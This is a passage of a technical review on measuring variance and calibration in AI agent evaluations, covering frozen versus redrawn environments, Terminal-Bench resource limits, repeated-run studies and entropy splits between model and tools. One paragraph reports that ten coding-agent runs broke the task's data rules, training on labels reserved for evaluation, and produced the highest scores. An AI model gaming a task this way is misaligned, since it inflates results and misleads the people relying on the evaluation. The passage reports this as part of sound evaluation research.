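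Published scores sometimes contain enough information for part of this calculation. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way of training coding agents and reports how a conventionally trained agent did on eight attempts at each of 500 software tasks. A single attempt succeeded 35.9% of the time, and at least one of two succeeded 43.4% of the time. Both must then have succeeded in 2 × 35.9 − 43.4, or 28.4%, of pairs. If the environment was the same each time, the variance between identical attempts is 0.075 out of a total of 0.230, or about a third. The other 0.155 is variance between tasks, which an agent that stated 36% on every task would fail to capture.

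### Ways to freeze an environment

| Method | What it holds fixed | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Saved tool responses | Answers to calls that someone recorded | Any call that nobody recorded |
| Snapshot of the machine | Files, installed software, databases | Clocks, outside services, anything the snapshot omits |
| Fixed random seeds | Simulated users, random faults | Timing, and anything that does not use the seed |
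| Fixed document collection | The result of every search within it | Pages outside the collection |

Most studies need more than one of these. Li and colleagues restore saved copies of a software repository so that an agent can return to an earlier step and try something else. They install packages from a private mirror with every version pinned, and replay recorded responses when tests contact outside websites. Before admitting a task, they run its known-correct solution three times with different seeds and shuffled test orders, and drop the task if any verdict changes. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from one task collection and 9.4% from another. In the first collection, verdicts usually changed because of the order in which a program listed the items in a set, randomised hash values or unstated time zones.

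Three reruns reliably catch only the less stable tests. A test that gives the wrong verdict one time in ten would pass this filter 73% of the time. Some variation also remained after filtering, such as the order in which the file system listed files.

A snapshot can leave out parts of the state that are easy to miss. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, restore a question-answering agent's tools twice at each decision they test, once for the action the agent chose and once for an alternative. They point out that the state includes things the agent never sees, such as counters inside the tools and the identity of the search index. A tool that refuses every call after the hundredth will behave differently in the second run if the snapshot leaves out its counter.

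If the environment draws its random numbers in the order of the agent's calls, two runs that start differently will meet different faults even with the same environment seed. Tying each draw to the content of the call avoids this. The model's seed must also differ between runs. If both runs of a frozen pair use the same model seed, they will usually be identical, so $F$ rises from 41% to 60% and the formula attributes all of the sampling randomness to the environment. Meng and colleagues deliberately link the random draws in their two branches, which reduces noise when comparing two actions but would ruin this measurement.

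#### When the agent makes a call that nobody recorded

Saved responses work well when an agent has few possible calls, but a web agent can word a search in too many ways to record them all. When it makes a search that wasn't saved, the frozen environment has no result to return, and the obvious workarounds all cause problems.

Returning an error for an unrecorded call creates a fault that the real tool would not have had. Suppose 10% of the frozen runs in the example make such a call, receive an error and fail. Their success rate drops from 60% to 54%, and $F$ drops from 41% to 33%. This is below the 37% for redrawn pairs, so the environment's part is −0.04. A clearly negative value suggests that the frozen environment differs from the live one.

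Forwarding the call to the live tool avoids the error, but then the environment is no longer frozen, and some of its variation moves into the remainder. Li and colleagues instead exclude the task if a request doesn't match the recording. In a calibration study this would bias the sample, because the tasks where agents explore most may well be the hard ones.

Freezing the source of the answers is better than freezing the answers themselves. Meng and colleagues use a fixed set of documents and a local search service that always returns the same results for the same query, so the agent can search for anything. If there is no fixed copy of the source, the evaluator can forward a call that has no recorded response once, save the response and return it to every later run that makes the same call in the same state. This works if the source changes little between runs.

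### The theory behind pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question. They let it see the first answer before it predicts the second, and measure how much its prediction changes. They compare this to copying from a neighbour, which can improve a student's guess but doesn't help a student who already knows the subject.

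For the agent in the example, one success raises the chance that a second run succeeds from 60% to 61.7% (0.37/0.60) if the environment is redrawn. Multiplying the increase by 0.60 gives 0.01, the ignorance part. If the second run uses the same frozen state, the chance rises from 60% to 68.3%, and the same multiplication gives 0.05, the ignorance and environment parts together.

Johnson and colleagues call a predictor second-order calibrated if it correctly reports the average and variance of the true probabilities among the cases it treats alike. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of runs, which have four possible results. A predictor calibrated on pairs therefore also reports the right variance, and every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one such predictor of pairs.

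A known variance also limits how many tasks can have true success rates far from the stated confidence. At most a share $\beta$ of tasks can be further away than $\sqrt{V/\beta}$, where $V$ is the variance. With $V = 0.01$, at most 5% of tasks can be more than 45 points from 60%. The limit is loose, since no task in the example is more than ten points away, but it holds for any distribution of tasks. For binary outcomes, Johnson and colleagues prove a version that holds even when the predictor is badly calibrated, if a separate set of pairs is available to correct its reported variance. Earlier work had shown that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible with one outcome per case without assumptions about the process.

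The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its squared error at 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. After they scrambled the centre of the pictures and added extra classes, the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 but its error rose to 0.148. The better of their two networks trained on pairs of labels estimated its error at 0.054 before these changes and 0.153 after them, and the actual errors were 0.052 and 0.150. So agreement within the ensemble was a poor guide to its error, and a second label for each picture largely solved the problem.

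#### From pairs to larger sets of runs

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from the variance to the whole distribution. A higher-order predictor reports a mixture, such as "half of the tasks like this have a 70% chance and half have a 50% chance". It is higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities follow that mixture among all the cases that receive it. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those cases, and its epistemic uncertainty equals the spread of their true probabilities. This theorem holds without assumptions about the process that generates the outcomes.

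Checking the whole mixture would require knowing the true probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define $k$th-order calibration, which requires only that the predictor be right about the results of $k$ independent runs per case. Ordinary calibration is the case $k = 1$. The upper bound on the mixture's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. When each run either succeeds or fails, the bound still allows an average error of up to five percentage points with 100 runs per task.

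Two runs per task are enough to estimate the average and variance of the tasks' chances of success, but not the shape of their distribution. Suppose 90% of tasks had a 63.3% chance of success and 10% had a 30% chance. The average would again be 60% and the variance 0.01, so two runs per task could not distinguish this group from one split evenly between 70% and 50%, though only this group has a small set of tasks that someone should clearly check. A third run would barely help, because all three runs would succeed 23.1% of the time in this group and 23.4% in the evenly split one.

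Splitting the variance doesn't require knowing the shape. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two runs per case are enough when $p(1-p)$ measures the noise, as it does here. Measuring it with entropy takes more runs per case. In their test on CIFAR-10H, which used entropy, the estimates kept improving well beyond two labels per picture.

Neither paper includes an environment that changes between runs. The agent design applies their result twice, once with the task as the case and once with the task in a particular state as the case. The design also requires that the case be repeatable. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient's health outcome happens only once, and the same is true of a task in which the agent has already sent an email or placed an order.

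*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a further check, called epistemic calibration, for predictors that report a spread. For every distribution the predictor reports, the success rate on the tasks given that distribution must match the distribution's mean. Suppose an agent states "60%, give or take 5" on some tasks and "60%, give or take 30" on equally many others. If it succeeds on 70% of the first group and 50% of the second, it is calibrated at 60% overall, but its 60% estimate is wrong for each group. One run per task is enough for this check, but passing it does not establish that the reported spread is correct.

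### Where the estimates go wrong

An agent that always fails has no variance. If it states 60% and fails every run of every task, $\mu$, $F$ and $R$ are all zero, and so are all three parts, although its confidence could hardly be worse. Ahdritz and colleagues give a similar case, a classifier that is certain of the wrong class every time and still has perfect estimates of the noise, since there is none. The split leaves out the gap between the confidence $c$ and the success rate, so a report should include it as a fourth part:

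$$\text{Brier score} = (c-\mu)^2 + \text{ignorance} + \text{environment} + \text{remainder}$$

For the agent that always fails, the first term is 0.36 and the others are zero.

Redrawn pairs can also measure the first two terms together. For outcomes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ of a redrawn pair, the product $(Y_1 - c)(Y_2 - c)$ averages to the squared distance between the confidence and the task's true success rate. Johnson and colleagues use this product in their guarantee for badly calibrated predictors. It averages 0.01 in the worked example and 0.36 for the agent that always fails. Because the product uses each task's own confidence, it helps when a study must merge groups. Merging calibrated tasks at 50% and 70% would add 0.01 to $R - \mu^2$, even though the confidences already reflect that difference, but would not affect the product.

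#### Too few repeats in each state

The variance of the success rates across states overestimates the environment's contribution, because the rates would differ by chance even if the states were identical. With $r$ runs in each state, the excess is the within-state variance divided by $r$. In the worked example, the within-state variance is 0.19, so five runs per state would add 0.038, and the environment would seem to contribute 0.078 instead of 0.04.

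Counting pairs avoids the problem, as long as nobody pairs a run with itself. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, analyse this for pass^k, the probability that $k$ attempts at a task all succeed. With $C$ successes in $N$ attempts, the unbiased estimate for two attempts is

$$\frac{C(C-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For three successes in five attempts, this gives 0.30, whereas squaring the success rate gives 0.36. $F$ is the average of the first value over tasks and frozen states.

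The estimates are meaningful only as averages over many tasks. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a task with no successes has an estimated variance of zero, even though the agent might be able to do it. An agent with a 45% chance of success would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

#### Imperfect replay

Li and colleagues measured how inexact replay affects their training method, which compares the result of the agent's actual run with that of a replay in which one action was different. They replaced the tool output at 5% or 10% of the replayed steps with one drawn at random from recorded reruns, then tested the trained agent on 500 software tasks.

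| Share of replayed steps with a redrawn output | 0% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, one replay per decision | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| Tasks solved, average of two replays | 36.6% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| Shift in the average difference between original and replay | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Even with 10% noise, the agent did better than the 33.4% achieved without replay on the same training budget. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs of the same method under that budget varied by about 0.6 points, so only the overall decline is informative. Li and colleagues stress that averaging more replays reduces random noise but not systematic error.

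That difference matters even more when splitting variance. Suppose the freeze fails at random, so that 10% of supposedly frozen pairs run in two different states. In the worked example, $F$ falls from 0.410 to 0.406, and the environment's part falls from 0.040 to 0.036. Suppose instead that replay lowers every success rate by two percentage points, a shift as large as the one Li and colleagues saw with 10% noise. $F$ then falls to 0.386, and the environment's part falls to 0.016, less than half its true size.

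The remedy is to give each kind of pair its own success rate. If $\mu_F$ and $\mu_R$ are the success rates in frozen and redrawn runs, the environment's part is

$$(F - \mu_F^2) - (R - \mu_R^2)$$

If replay shifts every success rate equally, this restores the 0.04 exactly. In the earlier case, where unrecorded calls spoiled 10% of the frozen runs, it gives 0.03, which is still too low but much closer than −0.04. The evaluator should also compare $\mu_F$ with $\mu_R$ directly. Comparing frozen runs only with one another can miss the problem, as it would have with the restored states that Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested.

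### How many tasks, states and repeats

Treating repeated runs of the same tasks as independent evidence can understate the uncertainty about an agent's performance on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show this with simulated data for 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. The success rate was 48%, and treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error for performance on tasks of this kind was 7.3 points, because there were only 20 tasks. More attempts at the same tasks kept shrinking the first figure but could not remove the uncertainty about other tasks.

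Their framework arranges an evaluation in levels, with scenarios containing tasks and tasks containing repeated attempts, and it carries the uncertainty upwards through each. The environment's randomness stays inside the variation between attempts, so in the worked example it would report 0.01 between tasks and 0.23 within them. Adding states as another level gives the variance of the measured success rate for $n$ tasks, $s$ states per task and $r$ runs per state:

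$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{ignorance} + \frac{\text{environment}}{s} + \frac{\text{remainder}}{s\,r}\right)$$

Adding repeats shrinks only the last term, adding states shrinks the last two, and adding tasks shrinks all of them. The trade-off is different for the three-part split. The table gives standard errors for three ways of arranging 4,000 runs in the worked example.

| Tasks × states × repeats | Ignorance (true value 0.01) | Environment (true value 0.04) | Success rate |
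|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 2 × 2 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.9 points |
| 400 × 2 × 5 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 1.1 points |
| 400 × 5 × 2 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 1.0 points |

The minimum is two states with two runs each, but other arrangements are better when many runs are possible. Five states with two runs each do nearly as well as any arrangement on the environment and the success rate, and much better on ignorance. A workable rule is therefore at least 100 tasks in each confidence group, five states per task and two runs per state. In the example, these 1,000 runs would give standard errors of 0.005 for ignorance, 0.011 for the environment and 1.9 points for the success rate. The environment's 0.04 would be clearly detectable, but the 0.01 for ignorance would be only about twice its standard error. If new states are hard to obtain, for instance because each requires waiting another day, two states with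 five runs each are a reasonable substitute.

Estimating the remainder to within 0.025 with 95% probability would take about 65,000 tasks per group under the general worst-case bounds of Ahdritz and colleagues, whereas a direct calculation for the worked example gives about 360 tasks with one frozen pair each. The real figure depends on the agent, so it is sensible to run a pilot and estimate the standard errors by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together.

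Ten confidence groups at 1,000 runs each would be too expensive for many studies. Using two or three wide groups, with the product formula to handle the different confidence values inside them, would reduce the total to 2,000 or 3,000 runs. Evaluators can also save runs by repeating only some tasks. Meng and colleagues choose which decisions to replay at random with known probabilities, then give the chosen ones more weight to account for those they skipped. Their best probability is proportional to the square root of the ratio of a decision's expected value to the estimate to its cost. Applied to tasks, this means that a task that costs four times as much to run as an equally informative one should be chosen half as often. Every task needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for a task that could never have been chosen.

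The results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter model before and after further training on five sets of business tasks. On the banking tasks, its success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the measured rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Raising the agent's confidence by 14 points on every task would have matched the average gain but been a change in the wrong direction on those 28, so a retrained agent needs new paired runs.

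## How much published results vary with the environment

The main published measurements do not combine frozen and redrawn pairs, so each can separate only some of the sources of variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) provides the clearest evidence about the environment alone. It varied only the computing resources available on a benchmark.

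### Resource limits on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's test cluster guaranteed each task that amount but also made it a hard limit, and shut down a task's container (the isolated system in which the agent works) as soon as it used more. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of cluster errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The scores also differed from those on the public leaderboard, which uses a host that lets containers exceed their limits briefly. Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

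| Limit, relative to the recommendation | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (strict) | 5.8% | |
| 3× | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to about three times the recommendation, the extra resources mostly prevent spurious failures. Under the strict limit, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that was going well. Errors fell by 3.7 points between the first two rows, but the success rate rose by only about 2 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Assuming that every crashed run would have succeeded with working tools would therefore make the agent look better than it is.

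Beyond that point, removing the limit prevented only another 1.6 points of errors, while success rose by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided error became a success, about two points of that gain must have come from runs that had not been ending in infrastructure errors. The agents were using the extra memory to solve tasks in ways that the tighter limit ruled out. For example, the task bn-fit-modify requires fitting a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing a large set of Python data-science libraries, which works with plenty of memory but runs out of memory under a tight limit before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

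This second effect is a change of task, not noise. Noise varies between runs under the same settings, so it averages out. But an agent that always starts by installing the large libraries will fail under the tight limit every time. The environment isn't faulty either, because a solution that fits within the limit exists. The event being predicted is therefore success within the memory limit, as with the time limits discussed earlier.

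Anthropic recommends setting guaranteed resources and the hard limit separately, with the limit chosen so that scores stay within noise of those at the guaranteed amount. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that limit was three times the recommended amount. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used this method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the output allowance, which are the model's behaviour.

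The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure the variation.

Only the resources changed, so the differences between settings isolate the effect of resources. Variation within a setting still combines sampling randomness with the remaining environment noise.

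### Repeating an evaluation with nothing changed

The largest study of repeated runs has the opposite design, with every setting held constant between repeats. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two scaffolds (also called harnesses) at two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable one.

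A sweep is one attempt at all 500 tasks. Across the ten sweeps of each combination, the best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between sweeps was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The variation persisted at temperature zero, where the standard deviation for the model Devstral-2 was 1.6 points with one scaffold and 1.7 with the other.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change how many tasks an agent solves. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Someone who lowers the temperature to get a steadier calibration score may therefore be measuring an agent that performs differently from the one people use.

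Runs usually diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median divergence came at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature zero. The difference then grows because each run conditions on its own earlier words. In one example at temperature zero, two runs had to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. Their first 93 tokens were identical, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked only in the file where it expected the code to be, and later put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

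Bjarnason and colleagues name both the software that runs the model and the environment as sources of randomness, and their design cannot separate the two. Even at temperature zero, rounding errors and how a server batches requests can change which token scores highest. Tool outputs and timing can also differ between runs. However, the Django runs diverged while the model was still reasoning about its first action, so no tool output could have caused it. The same is probably true of most runs that diverged this early, though tools may have added to the differences later.

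*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and resets the software to the same state before each run. On one task, the same model's score still ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs. The paper concludes that the environment cannot explain this variation. That is probably right for a difference this large, although response times can still vary after a reset. The paper chose this task to illustrate the problem, so its range is weak evidence of how much scores vary on a typical task.

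### How much of the variance lies between identical runs

The results of Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance in outcomes is between repeated runs of the same task. With the second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across sweeps. If tasks vary independently, this implies an average variance within each task of 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. The total variance was 0.23, so about half of it was between identical runs, although this share is imprecise because it comes from only ten sweeps. The figures from Li and colleagues gave about a third for another coding agent.

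An evaluator who has the results for each task can also check the assumption that tasks vary independently. If the success rate varies more between sweeps than the variation within tasks predicts, something, such as a slow server, affected many tasks at once.

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 combinations of a coding scenario and a simulated user. It passed the automatic checks all five times on 15 combinations, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Counting pairs of runs, as for frozen pairs, attributes about 64% of the variance to differences between repeats and 36% to differences between scenarios. The share between repeats also includes variation in how the simulated users behave, since a language model plays them.

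An environment fault that affects every run adds nothing to this variance. Kimi K2.6 came last on the AgentLens leaderboard, but Podivilov and colleagues traced its score mainly to a bug at the company hosting the model, which garbled the arguments of its tool calls. Repeating the evaluation would have reproduced the low score. The model was also partly at fault, since 15 of the 21 reviews of its runs describe it retrying nearly the same call after an error message had listed the missing fields.

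#### Runs that never make a real attempt

Wiedmann and colleagues compared configurations of an agent on scientific tasks. Across the three tasks they pooled, differences between configurations explained 39.4% of the variance in the scores of completed runs. The other 60.6% came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

The second figure combines two kinds of variation. In about a fifth of the completed runs, the agent made no real attempt, which the researchers defined as failing to score clearly better than a trivial answer. These failures can have extreme scores, so they inflate the variance out of proportion to their number. Among real attempts, configurations explained 46.1% of the variance and repetition 53.9%. This calculation selects runs by their outcome, which can bias it, so Wiedmann and colleagues report results both with and without the failures.

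They did not separate the effects of the environment from those of the model's random draws. Up to eight runs shared a model server at a time, so a busy server could have slowed some of them. But one result suggests that the environment had little effect on the scores. On the task of estimating galaxies' distances from images, 89% to 92% of completed runs made no real attempt when the agent received no extra information. When it received a full recipe, every completed run matched the reference score. The machines and time limits were the same in both cases, so most of the variation in scores probably came from what the agent did without the recipe. The environment may still have affected which runs finished.

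#### Fifty-two runs of one task

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task in more depth. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the program's AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one, on a million flights the agents never saw. The researchers paired three agents with two open-weight models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times.

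The pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the median standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107). The choice of pairing explains about 9% of the variance, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, and variation between identical runs explains the other 91%. Comparing two pairings on the same model by the average of three runs each put the weaker one ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

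Two sources together account for less than 1% of the variance between runs in this study. Retraining the same program changed its score by about 0.0002, and the finite number of test flights added an error of about 0.0005. The rest of the variance is a mix of the model's random draws and any changes at the companies hosting the models. In a later batch of runs on a larger model, the first and second halves had the same average score to four decimal places, so slow drift was probably not a large part of the variance.

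Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on labels reserved for evaluation, and they included the seven highest scores. The figures above exclude them. Including them would raise the typical variance between runs by about half, so a few runs with fundamentally different behavior can be mistaken for a lot of noise.

#### When nobody repeats the runs

Leaderboards cover many more models and tasks but include few repeated runs. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They modelled the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, and estimated a standard deviation for each source of variation. Squaring each standard deviation and dividing by the sum of the squares gives that source's approximate share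 of the variance.

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Which benchmark | 31% |
| Which task within the benchmark | 30% |
| Scaffold, including how its effect varies by task and benchmark | 11% |
| Model, including how its effect varies by task and benchmark | 9% |
| Particular combinations of model and scaffold | 2% |
| Remainder | 17% |

Hardy and colleagues' statistical model fixes the variance of the remainder at π²/3, so the remainder is not an estimate of noise. They could not measure the variation between identical runs because few combinations of task, model and scaffold appear more than once. The remainder includes both sampling randomness and environment noise, but these data are not enough to estimate the size of either. Some of the other shares are also very uncertain, especially the scaffold's.

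The researchers also calculated reliability, the share of variance in measured performance that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. It was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models considered apart from their scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of additional tasks would raise the figures for models by at most about 0.10. A calibration gap depends on the success rate, so a gap measured with one scaffold is evidence about that combination of model and scaffold, and not necessarily about the model.

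Some evaluations try to remove the variance caused by the environment before splitting the rest into components. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and excludes runs with signs of infrastructure failure, such as a dead test machine or no tool calls. The remaining runs still include faults that leave no such signs, and excluding only failed runs biases the success rate upwards. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns methods that evolve better agents automatically, separates the noise in evaluating a finished agent from real differences between the agents that repeated evolution produces. The evaluation noise combines variation from the choice of tasks, sampling and the environment.

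### From score differences to confidence gaps

A 6-point environment effect can make a calibrated agent look miscalibrated by 6 points, or reverse the direction of an error without changing the ECE. Suppose an agent states 63% confidence on every task and succeeds in 60% of runs under a strict memory limit and 66% without it. The agent looks 3 points overconfident with the limit and 3 points underconfident without it, but the ECE is 0.03 both times.

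The gap can be much larger among tasks to which the agent gave the same confidence. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so a 6-point rise could mean that five or six tasks went from certain failure to certain success. If five of them were in a group of 20 tasks with the same confidence, that group's success rate would rise by 25 points.

Six points is less than a sixth of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2-Codex. An effect of this size matters more for claims that an agent is nearly calibrated, or slightly better calibrated than another.

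#### How many runs a 3-point gap needs

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below three points unless the evaluations used matching, documented set-ups. Even with matching set-ups, chance can produce a gap of that size. To compare two agents, or one agent in two environments, the usual approximation for the number of sweeps each needs is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{g^2}$$

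where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between sweeps and $g$ is the gap. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points found by Bjarnason and colleagues, a 3-point gap needs 16 × 2.25/9, or four sweeps each. The full range of standard deviations they observed gives between one and six. Comparing one agent's success rate with its own average confidence takes half as many sweeps, because only one of the two numbers is noisy if the confidence is fixed for each task.

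| Comparison | 3-point gap | 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's confidence and success rate, same 500 tasks | 2 sweeps (1,000 runs) | 1 sweep (500 runs) |
| Two agents or two environments, same 500 tasks | 4 sweeps each (2,000 runs) | 1 sweep each (500 runs) |
| One agent's confidence and success rate, for all tasks of this kind | About 2,100 tasks, one run each | About 520 tasks, one run each |

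The first two rows assume that the evaluator knows the standard deviation, since one or two sweeps are too few to estimate it. They also apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. The last row treats the tasks as a sample from a larger set, and assumes a 60% success rate and confidence that doesn't track difficulty. If confidence did track difficulty, fewer tasks would be needed. For an ECE with several confidence groups, detecting a 3-point gap in any one group takes about as many tasks in that group as the last row lists, though fewer are enough if the group's success rate is near 0 or 100%.

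Small benchmarks fall far short of this. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* examined the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, where each agent attempts the 89 tasks at least five times. It found that 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs of agents differed by no more than noise when the tasks were treated as a sample. Calibration measurements have a similar limit. With 89 tasks, five runs per task, a 60% success rate and half of the variance between tasks, the smallest confidence gap an evaluator could detect 80% of the time is about 11 points.

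All these numbers depend on the environment staying the same from one sweep to the next. Suppose instead that server load shifts the success rate on the 500 tasks by a random amount each day, with a standard deviation of two points. Six sweeps on six different days would be enough to detect a 3-point gap between an agent's confidence and its average success rate, but six sweeps on one day would reliably detect only gaps of about six points or more, because they would all share that day's shift. Spreading the sweeps over more days would not reveal the effect of a memory limit that never changes, so the evaluator also has to run the tasks under at least two limits.

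## Splitting entropy between the model and its tools

Paired runs measure the environment's average effect over many tasks, so they don't show how much of the uncertainty in one particular run comes from the tools. Several research groups have used entropy to address this, because the entropies of successive steps can be added. If every step belongs either to the model or to a tool, one could in principle total the two kinds separately. This would split the uncertainty by where the variation arises, whereas the general entropy and mutual-information formula separates chance from ignorance.

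### One question and one tool call

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, work out the simplest case. A model reads a question $x$, writes a tool call $a$, receives an output $z$ and writes an answer $y$. They assume that the output depends only on the call, and that the call affects the answer only through the output. The probability of the whole sequence is then a product of three factors,

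$$p(a, z, y \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\; p(z \mid a)\; p(y \mid z, x)$$

and its entropy is the sum of the entropies of the call, the output and the answer. That sum is too large if one cares only about the answer, because it also counts differences between runs that end with the same answer. Two wordings of a search that return the same page would add to it. The formula therefore subtracts whatever remains uncertain about the call and the output once the answer is known:

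$$H(y \mid x) = \underbrace{H(a \mid x)}_{\text{call}} + \underbrace{H(z \mid a)}_{\text{tool output}} + \underbrace{H(y \mid z, x)}_{\text{answer}} - \underbrace{H(a \mid x, y) - H(z \mid a, x, y)}_{\text{unknown even given the answer}}$$

Sampling from the model gives estimates of the call and answer terms. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy assume that the entropy of the tool's output is known, as it is when the tool is a classifier that reports probabilities. The subtracted terms are much harder to obtain, because finding how likely each call was, given the answer, means considering every call the model could have written and every output that could have followed.

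They therefore propose a shortcut, the strong tool approximation, which keeps only two terms:

$$H(y \mid x) \approx H(y \mid z, x) + H(z \mid a)$$

This works under two conditions. The answer must depend so strongly on the tool's output that it reveals the output, which makes $H(z \mid a, x, y)$ close to zero. The question must contain everything needed to write the call, so that the answer reveals nothing more about the call and the two terms for the call cancel. The paper's example is a medical assistant that calls a diagnostic model. The assistant can suggest a treatment once it has the diagnosis but could not have made the diagnosis itself, and knowing the treatment would not help it fill in the patient's blood results in the call.

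Suppose a tool answers "yes" with 90% probability and "no" with 10%, so its answer has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The table compares the shortcut with the true entropy of the system's answer. In every row except the last, the agent always makes the same call.

| What the agent does | Answer entropy given the output | Tool entropy | Shortcut | True entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the tool | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
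| Answers "yes" whatever the tool returns | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Copies "yes", but copies "no" only 80% of the time | 0.072 | 0.469 | 0.541 | 0.402 |
| Picks one of two calls at random, one always returning "yes" and the other "no", and copies the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the agent copies the tool, someone who measured only the entropy of the answer after the output had arrived would find zero and miss all of the uncertainty. The shortcut gets this case right. When the agent ignores the tool, the shortcut counts noise that never reaches the answer. In the bottom row it misses a whole bit, because all the variation comes from the agent's choice of call. The size of the error follows from the full formula:

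$$\text{shortcut} - \text{truth} = H(z \mid a, x, y) - \bigl[H(a \mid x) - H(a \mid x, y)\bigr]$$

So the shortcut is too high when the answer loses information about the output, and too low when the answer reveals which call the agent made.

If an answer has only a few possible values, one can avoid the subtracted terms by running the whole system many times, tool included, and taking the entropy of the answers. This takes more calls, and it works only if the tool draws a new output each time instead of returning a stored one.

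None of these entropies measures whether the tool is right. If a search engine always returns last spring's copy of the museum's page, its output entropy is zero, and so is the answer entropy of an agent that reads the page faithfully, even though the answer is wrong every time. Entropy can reveal intermittent faults, but not a silent fault that never varies.

### Early evidence from small models

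Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the shortcut on questions that need a classifier. One set used the Iris data, in which a flower's measurements determine its species. A typical question described a flower and asked which of two collectors would want it. The other set asked which of two treatments suits a patient, depending on whether she has diabetes. For half the questions the classifier chose a class at random, and for the rest it gave the correct class a high probability. The researchers measured the answer's uncertainty by semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before calculating their spread.

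Another test replaced the classifier with a retrieval system, which picks a passage from a collection for the model to use in answering a yes/no question. The tool's entropy measured the spread of the probabilities the retrieval system assigned to its five best matches. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. For the AUROC, lower uncertainty counts as higher confidence.

| Questions | Answer entropy alone | Tool entropy alone | Sum of the two | Full formula, subtracted terms estimated |
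|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.615 | 0.806 | 0.845 | 0.766 |
| Diabetes | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.791 | 0.635 |
| Retrieval | 0.570 | 0.629 | 0.648 | Not calculated |

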